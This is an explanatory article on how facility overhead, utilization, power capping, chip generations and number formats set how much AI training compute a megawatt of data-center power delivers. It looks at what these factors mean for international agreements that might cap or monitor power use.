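# How chip generations and number formats change the training compute a megawatt can deliver

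## Why an AI agreement might count megawatts, and what a megawatt buys

The largest AI models are trained in data centers that draw as much electricity as a town or a small city. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would pause or cap the training of the most capable models, and several of these proposals treat electricity use as something inspectors could monitor. This is sensible because a data center needs power all day, a meter can record it, and much of the equipment that handles it stands outdoors. But power is only an input to computation, which is what the parties to such an agreement care about. The amount of computation a megawatt supports keeps growing because chip designers get more arithmetic out of each unit of energy and developers have moved training to numbers with fewer bits.

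### Power, energy and operations

Power is the rate of energy use. One watt is one joule per second, so a megawatt (MW) is a million joules per second, about what a thousand American homes draw. A site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses 3.6 billion joules of energy, which appear on the utility bill as one megawatt-hour. If the draw P(t) varies over a period T, the energy used is E = ∫P(t)dt over that period, and the average power is E divided by T. *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026) applies these definitions to AI training and measures efficiency as operations divided by energy. A limit in megawatts does not limit how long a site can run, so with the same type of chip, a 10 MW site can do in ten months what a 100 MW site does in one.

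The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s measures operations per second, just as watts measure joules per second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

### What a training run does

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each step of training, the chips pass a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that do thousands of these multiplications in parallel. In a large run, the accelerators calculate together and then exchange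 results before any of them can continue. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle takes about a second. It repeats for weeks or months.

A computer stores each number as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the length of the string determines how many different values it can represent: 65,536 with 16 bits, 256 with 8, and 16 with 4. The chip rounds any number that falls between two of those values. A number format defines which value each string stands for, and the formats that matter here are BF16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Training can work despite a surprising amount of rounding. Each change to a parameter is already a rough estimate, since it comes from a small sample of the data, and each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms whose rounding errors often partly cancel. Very short formats still need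 extra care. The benefit of shorter numbers is that they take less energy to move and multiply.

Frontier training is visible to outsiders because of its scale. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts recent frontier training at around 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, they would need about 400 million years. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives 5×10^26 operations and a cluster equal to about 100,000 H100s. The H100, an NVIDIA accelerator, is the field's yardstick and has a peak of about 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. One H100 running at that peak would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4.

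Chips in a real training run fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 percent of peak when it uses a model's training compute to estimate the size of the cluster that trained it. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about ten weeks to perform 5×10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers, or about twenty weeks with 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is half as high. A developer who wants a result within a year therefore needs a great many accelerators running at once and drawing power throughout.

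### Why negotiators look at power

Training compute matters to an agreement because the most capable models tend to be those trained with the most compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, calls it a useful though imperfect proxy for capability in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas computing hardware is physical, so inspectors can find it, measure it and restrict access to it.

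Electricity meters already exist, but the tools for the more obvious approach, counting the operations themselves, are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that treaty proposals rely on but that do not yet exist "at governance grade", and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated on-chip verification to take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips. An inspector can clamp an electricity meter around a cable that feeds the building, without having to trust the chips inside or the people who run them.

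Power appears often in proposals for AI agreements, mostly as a means of finding and checking sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Five include monitoring of power consumption, and none sets its threshold in megawatts. An analyst would search utility records for a high load that stays flat day and night. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW in this pattern, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can too, so a flat 10 MW load is only a reason to investigate a site.

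Outsiders can also estimate a data center's power without its owner's cooperation, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers describes how analysts look in satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. They estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and its fans, multiply by the number of units, and correct for overheads. For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. The method can fail (some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside), but Epoch AI estimates that four in five of its figures for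 the power drawn by a site's computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Power capacity also takes time to build. The property news site GlobeSt, in *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), reports from Epoch AI's data that large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A party that cheated by building a big new site would therefore usually give the others many months to notice. Some sites are built faster, and Ostrovsky cites a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days. Even so, Epoch AI says low-resolution satellite images of a given place arrive roughly every three days, so a four-month project would be photographed about forty times, though clouds would obscure some of the images.

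Power may not be the best thing to monitor. MIRI recommends tracking chips first, because many data centers train no AI and the chip supply chain has chokepoints that are easier to guard. A state can also generate electricity where no utility keeps records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Both objections concern finding sites. Even at a known site with a perfect meter, a power reading alone doesn't determine how much training compute is available, because that also depends on the chip generation and number format.

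### From megawatts to operations

The difficulty is easiest to see in the relation that links a site's power to the training it can do:

**training compute = site power × time × peak operations per joule × utilization ÷ facility overhead**

A site's power multiplied by time is the energy it uses. Only part of that energy reaches the accelerators, and the rest goes to other processors, networking, power conversion and cooling. Facility overhead is total site power divided by accelerator power (Epoch AI estimates about 2.4 for data centers built around one recent NVIDIA system). Peak operations per joule is the accelerator's top speed in FLOP/s divided by its rated power in watts, and it varies with the number format. Utilization is the share of that top speed that the training run achieves.

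The numbers in this example are invented. A site draws 100 MW for 10 million seconds, a little under four months, and so uses 10^15 joules. Its overhead is 2, so half of the energy, 5×10^14 joules, reaches the accelerators. Each accelerator draws 1,000 watts and has a peak of 10^15 operations per second in the developer's chosen format, or 10^12 operations per joule. At constant peak, the accelerators would do 5×10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization, they do 2×10^26.

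The operator could replace the accelerators with ones that do four times as many operations per joule, through better design, a shorter number format or both. If overhead and utilization stay the same, the site could do 8×10^26 operations in the same time, under four months, while still drawing 100 MW. Alternatively, a site that draws 25 MW could do the original run of 2×10^26 operations in that time.

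The meter gives the same reading for both 100 MW runs because it measures only power and time. The last three factors in the formula together make up the site's compute per megawatt, which was 2×10^17 FLOP/s in the first case and 8×10^17 FLOP/s in the second. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise notes that tamper-detecting power meters can verify how much energy the chips use, but not the computation they perform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the pattern of the power draw may help distinguish the development of a model from its everyday use, but this still leaves the number of operations unknown.

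Epoch AI's analysts need to know which chips a site uses when they estimate its compute from the outside. They estimate the site's power from cooling equipment visible in photographs, divide it by the power per chip and the overheads to get the number of chips, and multiply by each chip's peak speed. Both steps depend on the type of chip. Often the analysts don't know the type, so they make an informed guess based on what the owner has been buying. For a Google site operating in early 2026, for example, they might assume a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs.

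The guess matters a good deal. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page puts the site at 237 MW of computing equipment and about 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by a factor of 1.7 and compute by a factor of 4.5, so each megawatt would deliver about 2.7 times as much compute. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so the whole gain comes from newer chips, and a move to 4-bit training would add to it.

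The record-holding sites show the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports, in two findings from 2026, that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. If both hold, compute per megawatt at the top end grows by a little over 40 percent a year, close to the roughly 40 percent that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

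Growth like this weakens an agreement whose terms stay fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers during which installed compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years in, it would need 5.74 months, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth policing after month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact month deserves little weight, but growth in compute does shorten the time needed to catch up. In the model, compute can grow by any means, including new construction. A cap on megawatts would stop much of that construction, but it would not stop an operator from putting better chips into an old building or training with shorter number formats on the chips already there.

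Such an operator can gain only a limited amount from better utilization and lower overhead. Utilization cannot exceed 100 percent and overhead cannot fall below 1, so perfecting both in the invented example would multiply the compute by five, and no real site comes near perfection in either. Operations per joule has no such simple ceiling. Anyone drafting a limit in megawatts needs to know how far these factors can change while the meter reading stays the same.

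## From the electricity meter to useful arithmetic

Only about 410 kilowatts of each megawatt entering a data center at peak load reach the accelerators, according to a breakdown Epoch AI published in December 2025. Cooling, lighting and power conversion losses take about 285 kilowatts, switches and management computers outside the servers take 90, and the other components inside the servers take 215. Epoch AI expresses the breakdown as three multipliers, ordered from the chip to the meter, whose product is the facility overhead: 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44.

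### Where the other 59 percent goes

The 1.53 is server power divided by accelerator power. Epoch AI took it from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 accelerators together with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and the links between chips. For every 1,000 watts of accelerator power, the other equipment in the servers adds 530 watts. The 1.14 covers the network between servers and comes from NVIDIA's reference design for a cluster of these racks. Both are design figures for a single product, not measurements, and a data center full of Google's TPUs will have its own ratios. Epoch AI nonetheless applies a rounded overhead of 2.5 to every chip that the five largest makers sold through 2025 to estimate that all those chips together would need about 30 gigawatts.

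The 1.4 is a version of power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of a building's efficiency. PUE is total facility power divided by the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging two figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis for AI sites with NVIDIA chips.

Estimates of PUE vary a lot. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) models an average of 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI equipment, against 1.45 for all American data centers in 2024. With a PUE of 1.145 instead of 1.4, facility overhead falls to 2.0 and the accelerators get half the site's power. With 1.55, the national average in 2018, they get 37 percent.

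Part of the gap between 1.145 and 1.4 comes from the choice of period. PUE is usually an annual average, while Epoch AI wants the ratio at full load, when cooling may need the most power. The higher figure is appropriate if the limit is on power at any moment, and the lower one if it is on energy over a year.

Most of the variation between buildings comes from cooling. A chiller is a large refrigerator, and its compressor uses a lot of electricity to make water colder than the air outside. If the racks can accept warm water, outside air can do most of the job. NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin racks for liquid that enters at 45°C, which is hotter than the outside air almost anywhere. Even so, a warm climate costs something: according to NVIDIA's documentation, a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, whereas one in Arizona may need it for much of the year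 and chillers on the hottest days. An older hall that cools its servers with air needs that air much colder, so its chillers run for longer. The type of chiller matters as well, since air-cooled and water-cooled ones differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. (PUE also flatters air-cooled halls a little, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment.)

Engineers size the cooling plant for the worst hour of the year. At other times the plant draws less power, and a site with suitable wiring can send the difference to its chips. Under a constant power cap, such a site can therefore train more in January than in July.

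### How much of the peak becomes training

Developers calculate utilization (in full, model FLOPs utilization) from the model's size and the speed at which it trains. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as many when the chips work out how much each parameter contributed to the error. So for each chip:

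**utilization = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens per second ÷ peak FLOP/s**

Arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory doesn't count.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a large training run in unusual detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained it in BF16 on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators for 21.9 days. Utilization was 21 percent when the run was going smoothly and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Only 77 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that Reflection kept. The rest went to failures, restarts, lost work and 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other work.

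Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives about 14 percent, and the totals give nearly the same answer. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3×10^24 operations, or 13 percent of what 6,144 chips could do in that time at the peak Reflection uses, 2.25×10^15 operations per second. Assuming 40 percent throughout, the figure that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses, would have overestimated the run's training compute by a factor of three.

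Much of the lost time was recoverable. The run stopped and restarted 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour to bring the chips back near full speed. Reflection held its fixes until the last fifth of the training steps, and productive time rose from 73 to 92 percent. Replacing one routine that had been crowding out communication on the chip shortened each step by 10 percent.

Other teams get far more computation from the same chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an NVIDIA paper on its training software, reports 1,233 trillion operations per second per GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Beam's 21 percent comes to about 470 trillion. NVIDIA benefited from 8-bit arithmetic and a model that does more work per token, so skill explains only part of the gap.

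A utilization figure means little unless the reader knows which number format's peak it is measured against. NVIDIA's engineers got 1,048 trillion operations per second from each GB200 on DeepSeek-V3, using 8-bit numbers. That is 42 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak but 21 percent of its 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the 16-bit peak even for 4-bit runs, so that a higher figure always means faster training. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) instead averages the peaks of the formats in use, weighted by the operations done in each. It describes a run on 6,144 GPUs that mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers. When engineers switched the run to BF16 alone for debugging, reported utilization rose although training speed hardly changed, because the peak in the denominator had dropped.

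Giving up the faster formats barely slowed that run, so arithmetic was probably not what limited its speed.

### Why faster arithmetic lowers utilization

NVIDIA's engineers measured matrix multiplication at about 70 percent of training step time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), and under 50 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds, 70 of them on multiplication, and a new chip doubles the speed of multiplication and nothing else. The step now takes 65 milliseconds. Training runs 1.54 times as fast on a chip with twice the peak speed, so utilization drops by almost a quarter. If multiplication took only 50 of the 100 milliseconds, training would run 1.33 times as fast and utilization would drop by a third, and even infinitely fast multiplication would only double the training speed.

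*LLMQ* (2025) reports a similar shortfall on consumer GPUs, where training sufficiently large models was about 50 percent faster with 8-bit arithmetic than with BF16, even though the peak speed of 8-bit arithmetic is twice as high.

The remaining time goes to moving data within the chip, exchanging it between chips, and waiting for instructions. Mixture-of-experts models exchange a lot of data because parts of the model sit on different chips and tokens have to be sent to them. Without careful optimization, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

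Chip makers improve memory and networking as well as peak speed. Between the H100 and the GB200, peak speed rose about 2.5-fold, but NVIDIA's measured speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose 2.8-fold, from 368 to 1,048 trillion operations per second. Utilization rose slightly, from about 18 to 21 percent of the 8-bit peak. The newer chip has 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and its fastest links join 72 chips instead of 8, which keeps the exchange of tokens off the slower network. The CPUs then became a bottleneck because they could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the accelerators busy. Utilization therefore doesn't have to fall with each generation, but maintaining it takes new hardware around the chip and months of software work.

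### Running chips below their rated power

A transistor switches by charging and discharging a capacitance, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the voltage. Switching power is therefore roughly proportional to V² × f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. A slower clock lets the chip work at a lower voltage. If the clock slows by 20 percent and the voltage drops by 10 percent, switching power falls to 0.8 × 0.9² = 65 percent while speed falls to 80 percent. The chip then does 23 percent more arithmetic per joule. An owner with plenty of chips and a fixed power supply could run 50 percent more of them this way and do more arithmetic in total.

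Real chips gain less because transistors stop working reliably below a minimum voltage, and because memory and leakage current draw power regardless of clock speed.

*Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 training runs on 8 to 32 H200 accelerators, with power caps between 200 watts and the full 700. In all 25 jobs tested, speed fell by a smaller percentage than power. The median ratio of percentage power saved to percentage speed lost was 1.27 for dense models and 1.43 for mixture-of-experts pretraining. Jobs that wait on memory lose the least speed, because the cap slows the H200's arithmetic but not its memory.

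These measurements cover only the accelerators, but a site must also power the CPUs and switches that support them. At a ratio of 1.43, cutting accelerator power by 30 percent reduces speed by 21 percent, so the chips do 13 percent more work per joule. By Epoch AI's factors, however, a 1,000-watt accelerator comes with 744 watts of other computing equipment, so capping the accelerator at 700 watts cuts the total only from 1,744 to 1,444 watts. The owner can then install 21 percent more chips, each 21 percent slower, and ends up with about 5 percent less compute. The calculation is rough, and a milder cap could do better because the last few percent of speed need the most voltage, but it shows that slowing the chips does not necessarily get more compute from a megawatt.

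NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion in its own tests. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025), by Narayanaswamy, Patel, Karlin and colleagues at the company, found that lowering the clock alone on B200 chips reduced performance by 10 percent and saved only 5 percent of data center power. Tuned profiles that also turn down the parts of the chip a job uses little achieved the same saving while reducing training performance by about 1 percent. With these profiles, four training jobs used 6 to 10 percent less energy, which means 6 to 11 percent more training from the same energy. The older H100 had more room for improvement. Across AI and scientific programs, its performance per watt rose by 12 to 32 percent, with slowdowns of 3 to 16 percent.

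Setting a chip's power cap too low can increase the energy it needs for the same work. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Blackwell chips on inference (using a finished model) rather than training, with one request at a time. A 400-watt cap did not slow the chips, but a 300-watt cap cut their speed by a factor of 3.1 and made each token take 2.5 times as much energy.

### Filling the power that racks leave unused

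Operators usually reserve enough power for every rack to draw its maximum at once, which rarely happens. NVIDIA's DSX MaxLPS, a package of software and site design, lets them use the spare power to connect more racks than the site could run at maximum draw. Its software measures the power draw of each accelerator and rack, finds unused reserved power, and resets each accelerator's power limit every few seconds to keep the total within the site's budget. The package also includes the power profiles and the 45°C cooling.

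NVIDIA projects that a site can run up to 40 percent more of its Rubin accelerators on the same supply than if it reserved the full rating for every rack. A Rubin rack of 72 accelerators is rated at up to 227 kilowatts, so with a PUE of 1.1 a megawatt would feed about 288 accelerators. In NVIDIA's illustrative case, it feeds 400.

That case and the measurements are both for inference. On GB200 racks, NVIDIA cut the power it reserved from 125 to 90 kilowatts per rack without losing throughput, which makes room for 39 percent more racks. NVIDIA's guide for operators, *Inference power pilot*, recommends treating 40 percent "only as an experiment starting point". NVIDIA also says that training leaves less headroom, as one would expect, because the chips in a training run compute and pause together, so when one rack reaches peak power, few others are idle and leaving power unused.

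Energy storage helps smooth brief swings in power draw. NVIDIA's GB300 racks include 65 joules of storage per accelerator, enough to supply 1,000 watts for 65 milliseconds. The operator can then reserve power capacity closer to the average draw than to the momentary peak.

Smith and colleagues assume that training servers are busy 80 percent of the time and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. A server that drew its full rating whenever it was busy would average 84 percent of that rating, which suggests there is room for about a fifth more servers, or more if busy servers draw less than their rating.

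MaxLPS mostly fills capacity that the site had reserved but wasn't drawing, so whether it helps under a megawatt limit depends on how the limit is defined. If the limit is on rated power or the size of the grid connection, the added compute doesn't count against it. The gain may be large, as Smith and colleagues put average use of grid connections at around 50 percent, because of backup capacity and maintenance. If the limit is on metered energy, the energy used by the additional racks counts like that of any other rack.

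### What each factor can add at constant power

The table starts from Epoch AI's overheads and Beam's performance and changes one factor at a time, keeping the chips and the power supply the same. The improvements to servers and networking are hypothetical and halve the power that each adds. The other improvements use figures given above.

| Change | Compute multiplied by | If perfect |
|---|---|---|
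| Cooling and power losses: 1.4 to 1.145 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| Other equipment in servers: 1.53 to 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Equipment outside servers: 1.14 to 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Utilization: 21 to 40 percent | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Productive time: 77 to 92 percent | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Tuned power profiles | 1.06 to 1.11 | not known |

The utilization row somewhat overstates the gain, because busier chips draw more power and a site already at its cap would have to run fewer of them. It is still by far the largest item. A developer in Reflection's position that improved its cooling, utilization, productive time and power settings by these amounts would get about three times the compute from the same megawatts. A developer already running at 40 percent utilization and 92 percent productive time could improve only its cooling and power settings, which together would give it about 1.3 times the compute.

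Nearly all of these are one-off gains. A site that has cut its cooling overhead from 40 percent to 14.5 has little left to cut, and productive time can't pass 100 percent. Engineers do have to retune utilization and power settings for every new chip, though. Utilization may drop when a faster chip arrives and recover as the software improves, but that recovery doesn't compound from one generation to the next.

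## What each chip generation adds per joule

Improvements in the chip itself do compound from one generation to the next. NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 could do at most 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and its H100 of 2022 could do 1.4 trillion. Smaller transistors explain less of such gains than they once did, and more now comes from how designers arrange the arithmetic and the memory around it.

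### Smaller transistors

The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. For about three decades, chipmakers reduced both together, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. Shrinking a transistor to 70 percent of its former length and width cut its capacitance to about 70 percent, and engineers could cut the voltage to 70 percent too. Energy per switch fell to 0.7 × 0.7² = 34 percent of its former value, so a joule powered 2.9 times as many switches.

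Voltage stopped falling with transistor size in the mid-2000s, at about one volt. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage but leaks a little current even when off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth-of-a-volt drop in the threshold. On a chip with billions of transistors, a much lower threshold would waste a lot of power on idle transistors. The supply voltage has to stay comfortably above the threshold, so it has barely changed since. The same shrink now cuts energy per switch to 70 percent of its previous value at best, which gives 1.4 times as many switches per joule.

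Chips can perform more operations per joule even when their transistors barely shrink. NVIDIA made the H100 and the Blackwell accelerator, the chip in its GB200 systems, on two versions of the same manufacturing process. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors and 2.5 times the peak speed, but only 1.7 times the rated power, so operations per joule rose by 47 percent. The gain in training was larger. NVIDIA's engineers measured a 2.8-fold speedup on DeepSeek-V3, which works out to 66 percent more training per joule of accelerator power.

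### Larger matrix units

A conventional processor core spends most of its energy on handling instructions. It has to fetch each one, decode it, find the numbers it refers to and route them to the right circuit. Suppose this takes 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, and a multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, takes 1. An instruction that does one multiply-add then uses 31 picojoules. If it does a hundred, the energy per multiply-add falls to 1.3 picojoules, and if it does a thousand, to 1.03.

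In NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that do nearly all the arithmetic in AI training, one instruction multiplies two small tables of numbers. NVIDIA has made this multiplication larger with each generation. Eight threads (parallel strands of a program) shared it on Volta chips, 128 threads share it on the H100, and two neighboring processor cores can share it on Blackwell. Enlarging it further can't keep saving much energy. With the invented numbers above, going from one multiply-add per instruction to a hundred saves 30 picojoules per multiply-add, and going from a hundred to a thousand saves only about a quarter of a picojoule more.

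Larger tables also reduce how much data the chip fetches per multiply-add. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes n³ multiply-adds but only 2n² input numbers, so doubling n halves the number of inputs fetched for each multiply-add. Blackwell's paired cores share the inputs that both need, and each core has 256 kilobytes of memory beside its tensor cores to keep intermediate results close by. For Rubin, Blackwell's successor, NVIDIA doubled one dimension of the tables again, and a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell can take two.

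### Shorter trips for data

Fetching a number can take far more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that reading 64 bits from memory outside the processor takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Those figures are for an older generation of chips, but improvements in logic circuits have not closed the gap.

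Much of that energy goes into charging wires, and shorter wires use less. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package, millimeters away instead of centimeters across a circuit board. Processors are also joined within a package. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, and the processors in AI accelerators have reached that limit. Blackwell and Rubin therefore each use two pieces of silicon of about the maximum size, joined by a dense link that carries 10 trillion bytes a second on Blackwell. Software treats the pair as one chip, and data that would otherwise leave the package stays inside it.

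Newer chips can move more data, so they don't necessarily use less energy on data movement even when each byte takes less energy to move. Rubin's memory can deliver up to 22 trillion bytes a second, against 8 trillion on Blackwell and 3.35 trillion on the H100, and its links to other accelerators carry twice as much as Blackwell's. Moving this data draws power whether or not the arithmetic gets faster in a given format.

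### The chips side by side

The rates on specification sheets can overstate a chip's speed on dense work, where it skips no zeros. NVIDIA lists 720 petaFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) in FP8 for a GB300 rack, or 10 for each of its 72 accelerators, but the dense rate is 5 per accelerator. The higher figure assumes that two of every four values are zero and that the chip skips them. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that programmers mostly ignored this feature because forcing half the values to zero reduces accuracy. Rubin has a more flexible version that skips zeros wherever they occur. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50 petaFLOP/s in FP4 depends on it, and the dense rate is 35.

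The table gives dense rates for single accelerators. The A100 figures come from IntuitionLabs, the H100 figures from DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, the GB200 figures from SemiAnalysis and the Rubin figures from NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the GB300 matches the GB200's speed in FP8 and BF16 and is faster only in FP4. The other two rows use AMD's and Google's own specifications. The last three columns divide speed by rated power.

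| Accelerator | Rated power (W) | BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 | FP4 | BF16 (trillion FLOP per joule) | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 400 | 312 | – | – | 0.78 | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| NVIDIA GB200 (2024) | 1,200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| NVIDIA GB300 (2025) | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
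| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | about 1,100 | 2,300 | 4,600 | – | 2.1 | 4.3 | – |

A dash means the chip has no faster circuits for that format. For example, an H100 can store 4-bit numbers, but it multiplies them no faster than 8-bit ones. Google's power figure covers a full system of 9,216 chips, which draws nearly 10 MW, so it includes equipment that the other rows leave out. An Ironwood chip on its own must therefore deliver more compute per joule than the table shows.

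On Nvidia's chips up to the GB200, halving the number of bits per number doubled the speed. AMD's and Google's chips follow the same rule. The rule fails for the GB300 in FP4, and for Rubin in FP8 as well. Applying it to Rubin's BF16 speed would give 8 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 16 in FP4, less than half the true figures.

The change in operations per joule from the GB200 to Rubin depends on the number format. In BF16, it is between a 17 percent loss and a 7 percent gain. In FP8 and FP4, operations per joule rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Compared with the GB300, Rubin's BF16 efficiency is between 3 percent lower and 24 percent higher.

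### Checking Rubin's power

Those ranges depend on Rubin's rated power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an original rating of 1,800 watts and reports, from an unofficial source, that NVIDIA raised it to 2,300 watts so that Rubin would clearly outperform AMD's next chip. Chu and his coauthors explain that both numbers now apply to the same hardware. NVIDIA offers settings of 1,800 watts for the best performance per watt and 2,300 watts for the highest speed, and customers can choose any limit up to the maximum.

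The faster setting raises a rack's power by 20 percent and its speed by much less. So the peak speeds in the table probably belong to the 2,300-watt setting, and dividing them by 1,800 watts would overstate efficiency. These figures imply that the slower setting is less than a sixth slower, so Rubin does between 1.85 and 2.2 trillion BF16 operations per joule at 1,800 watts. It would reach the upper figure only if it lost no speed.

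Rack ratings offer a check that avoids the chip's own wattage. NVIDIA uses 227 kilowatts for a Rubin rack at the high setting, and its tests on GB200 racks started from 125 kilowatts. Dividing the dense peak of each 72-accelerator rack by its power gives:

- in BF16, 1.44 trillion operations per joule for the GB200 and 1.27 trillion for Rubin, a loss of 12 percent
- in FP8, 2.9 trillion and 5.6 trillion
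- in FP4, 5.8 trillion and 11.1 trillion

Compute per joule nearly doubles for the short formats and falls slightly for BF16, as the chip figures suggest. Rated power is the same for every format, but a chip may draw less than its rating when multiplying BF16 numbers, in which case BF16 does somewhat better in practice. Only measurements on running racks could show how much better.

NVIDIA's product page describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin accelerators and a dense FP4 peak of 1.4×10^21 operations per second, a figure that is easy to misread. It works out to 14 trillion operations per joule for the whole site, almost as many as a single chip achieves at 2,300 watts, which would leave almost no power for cooling, CPUs and switches. The figure is this high because the design relies on MaxLPS. At their full rating, the racks would draw 126 MW before any cooling, so the site could not run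 every chip at its peak at once.

### Why 16-bit arithmetic stood still

Chu and his coauthors trace Rubin's speed to specific changes. The chip has 224 processor cores where Blackwell has 160, and its clock runs 25 percent faster. Those two changes multiply speed by 1.75 in every format. NVIDIA also doubled the width of the tensor cores, but only for FP8 and FP4, which brings the increase in those formats to 3.5. (In BF16 NVIDIA lists an increase of 1.6, not 1.75, perhaps because the chip can't hold its top clock speed in that format.)

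Rated power rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. In BF16, this cancels the whole gain in throughput, even though Rubin's transistors are a generation smaller. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the new memory and links also use power. In FP8 and FP4, the wider tensor cores do twice as much arithmetic per clock cycle with much of the same overhead, so a large gain per joule remains.

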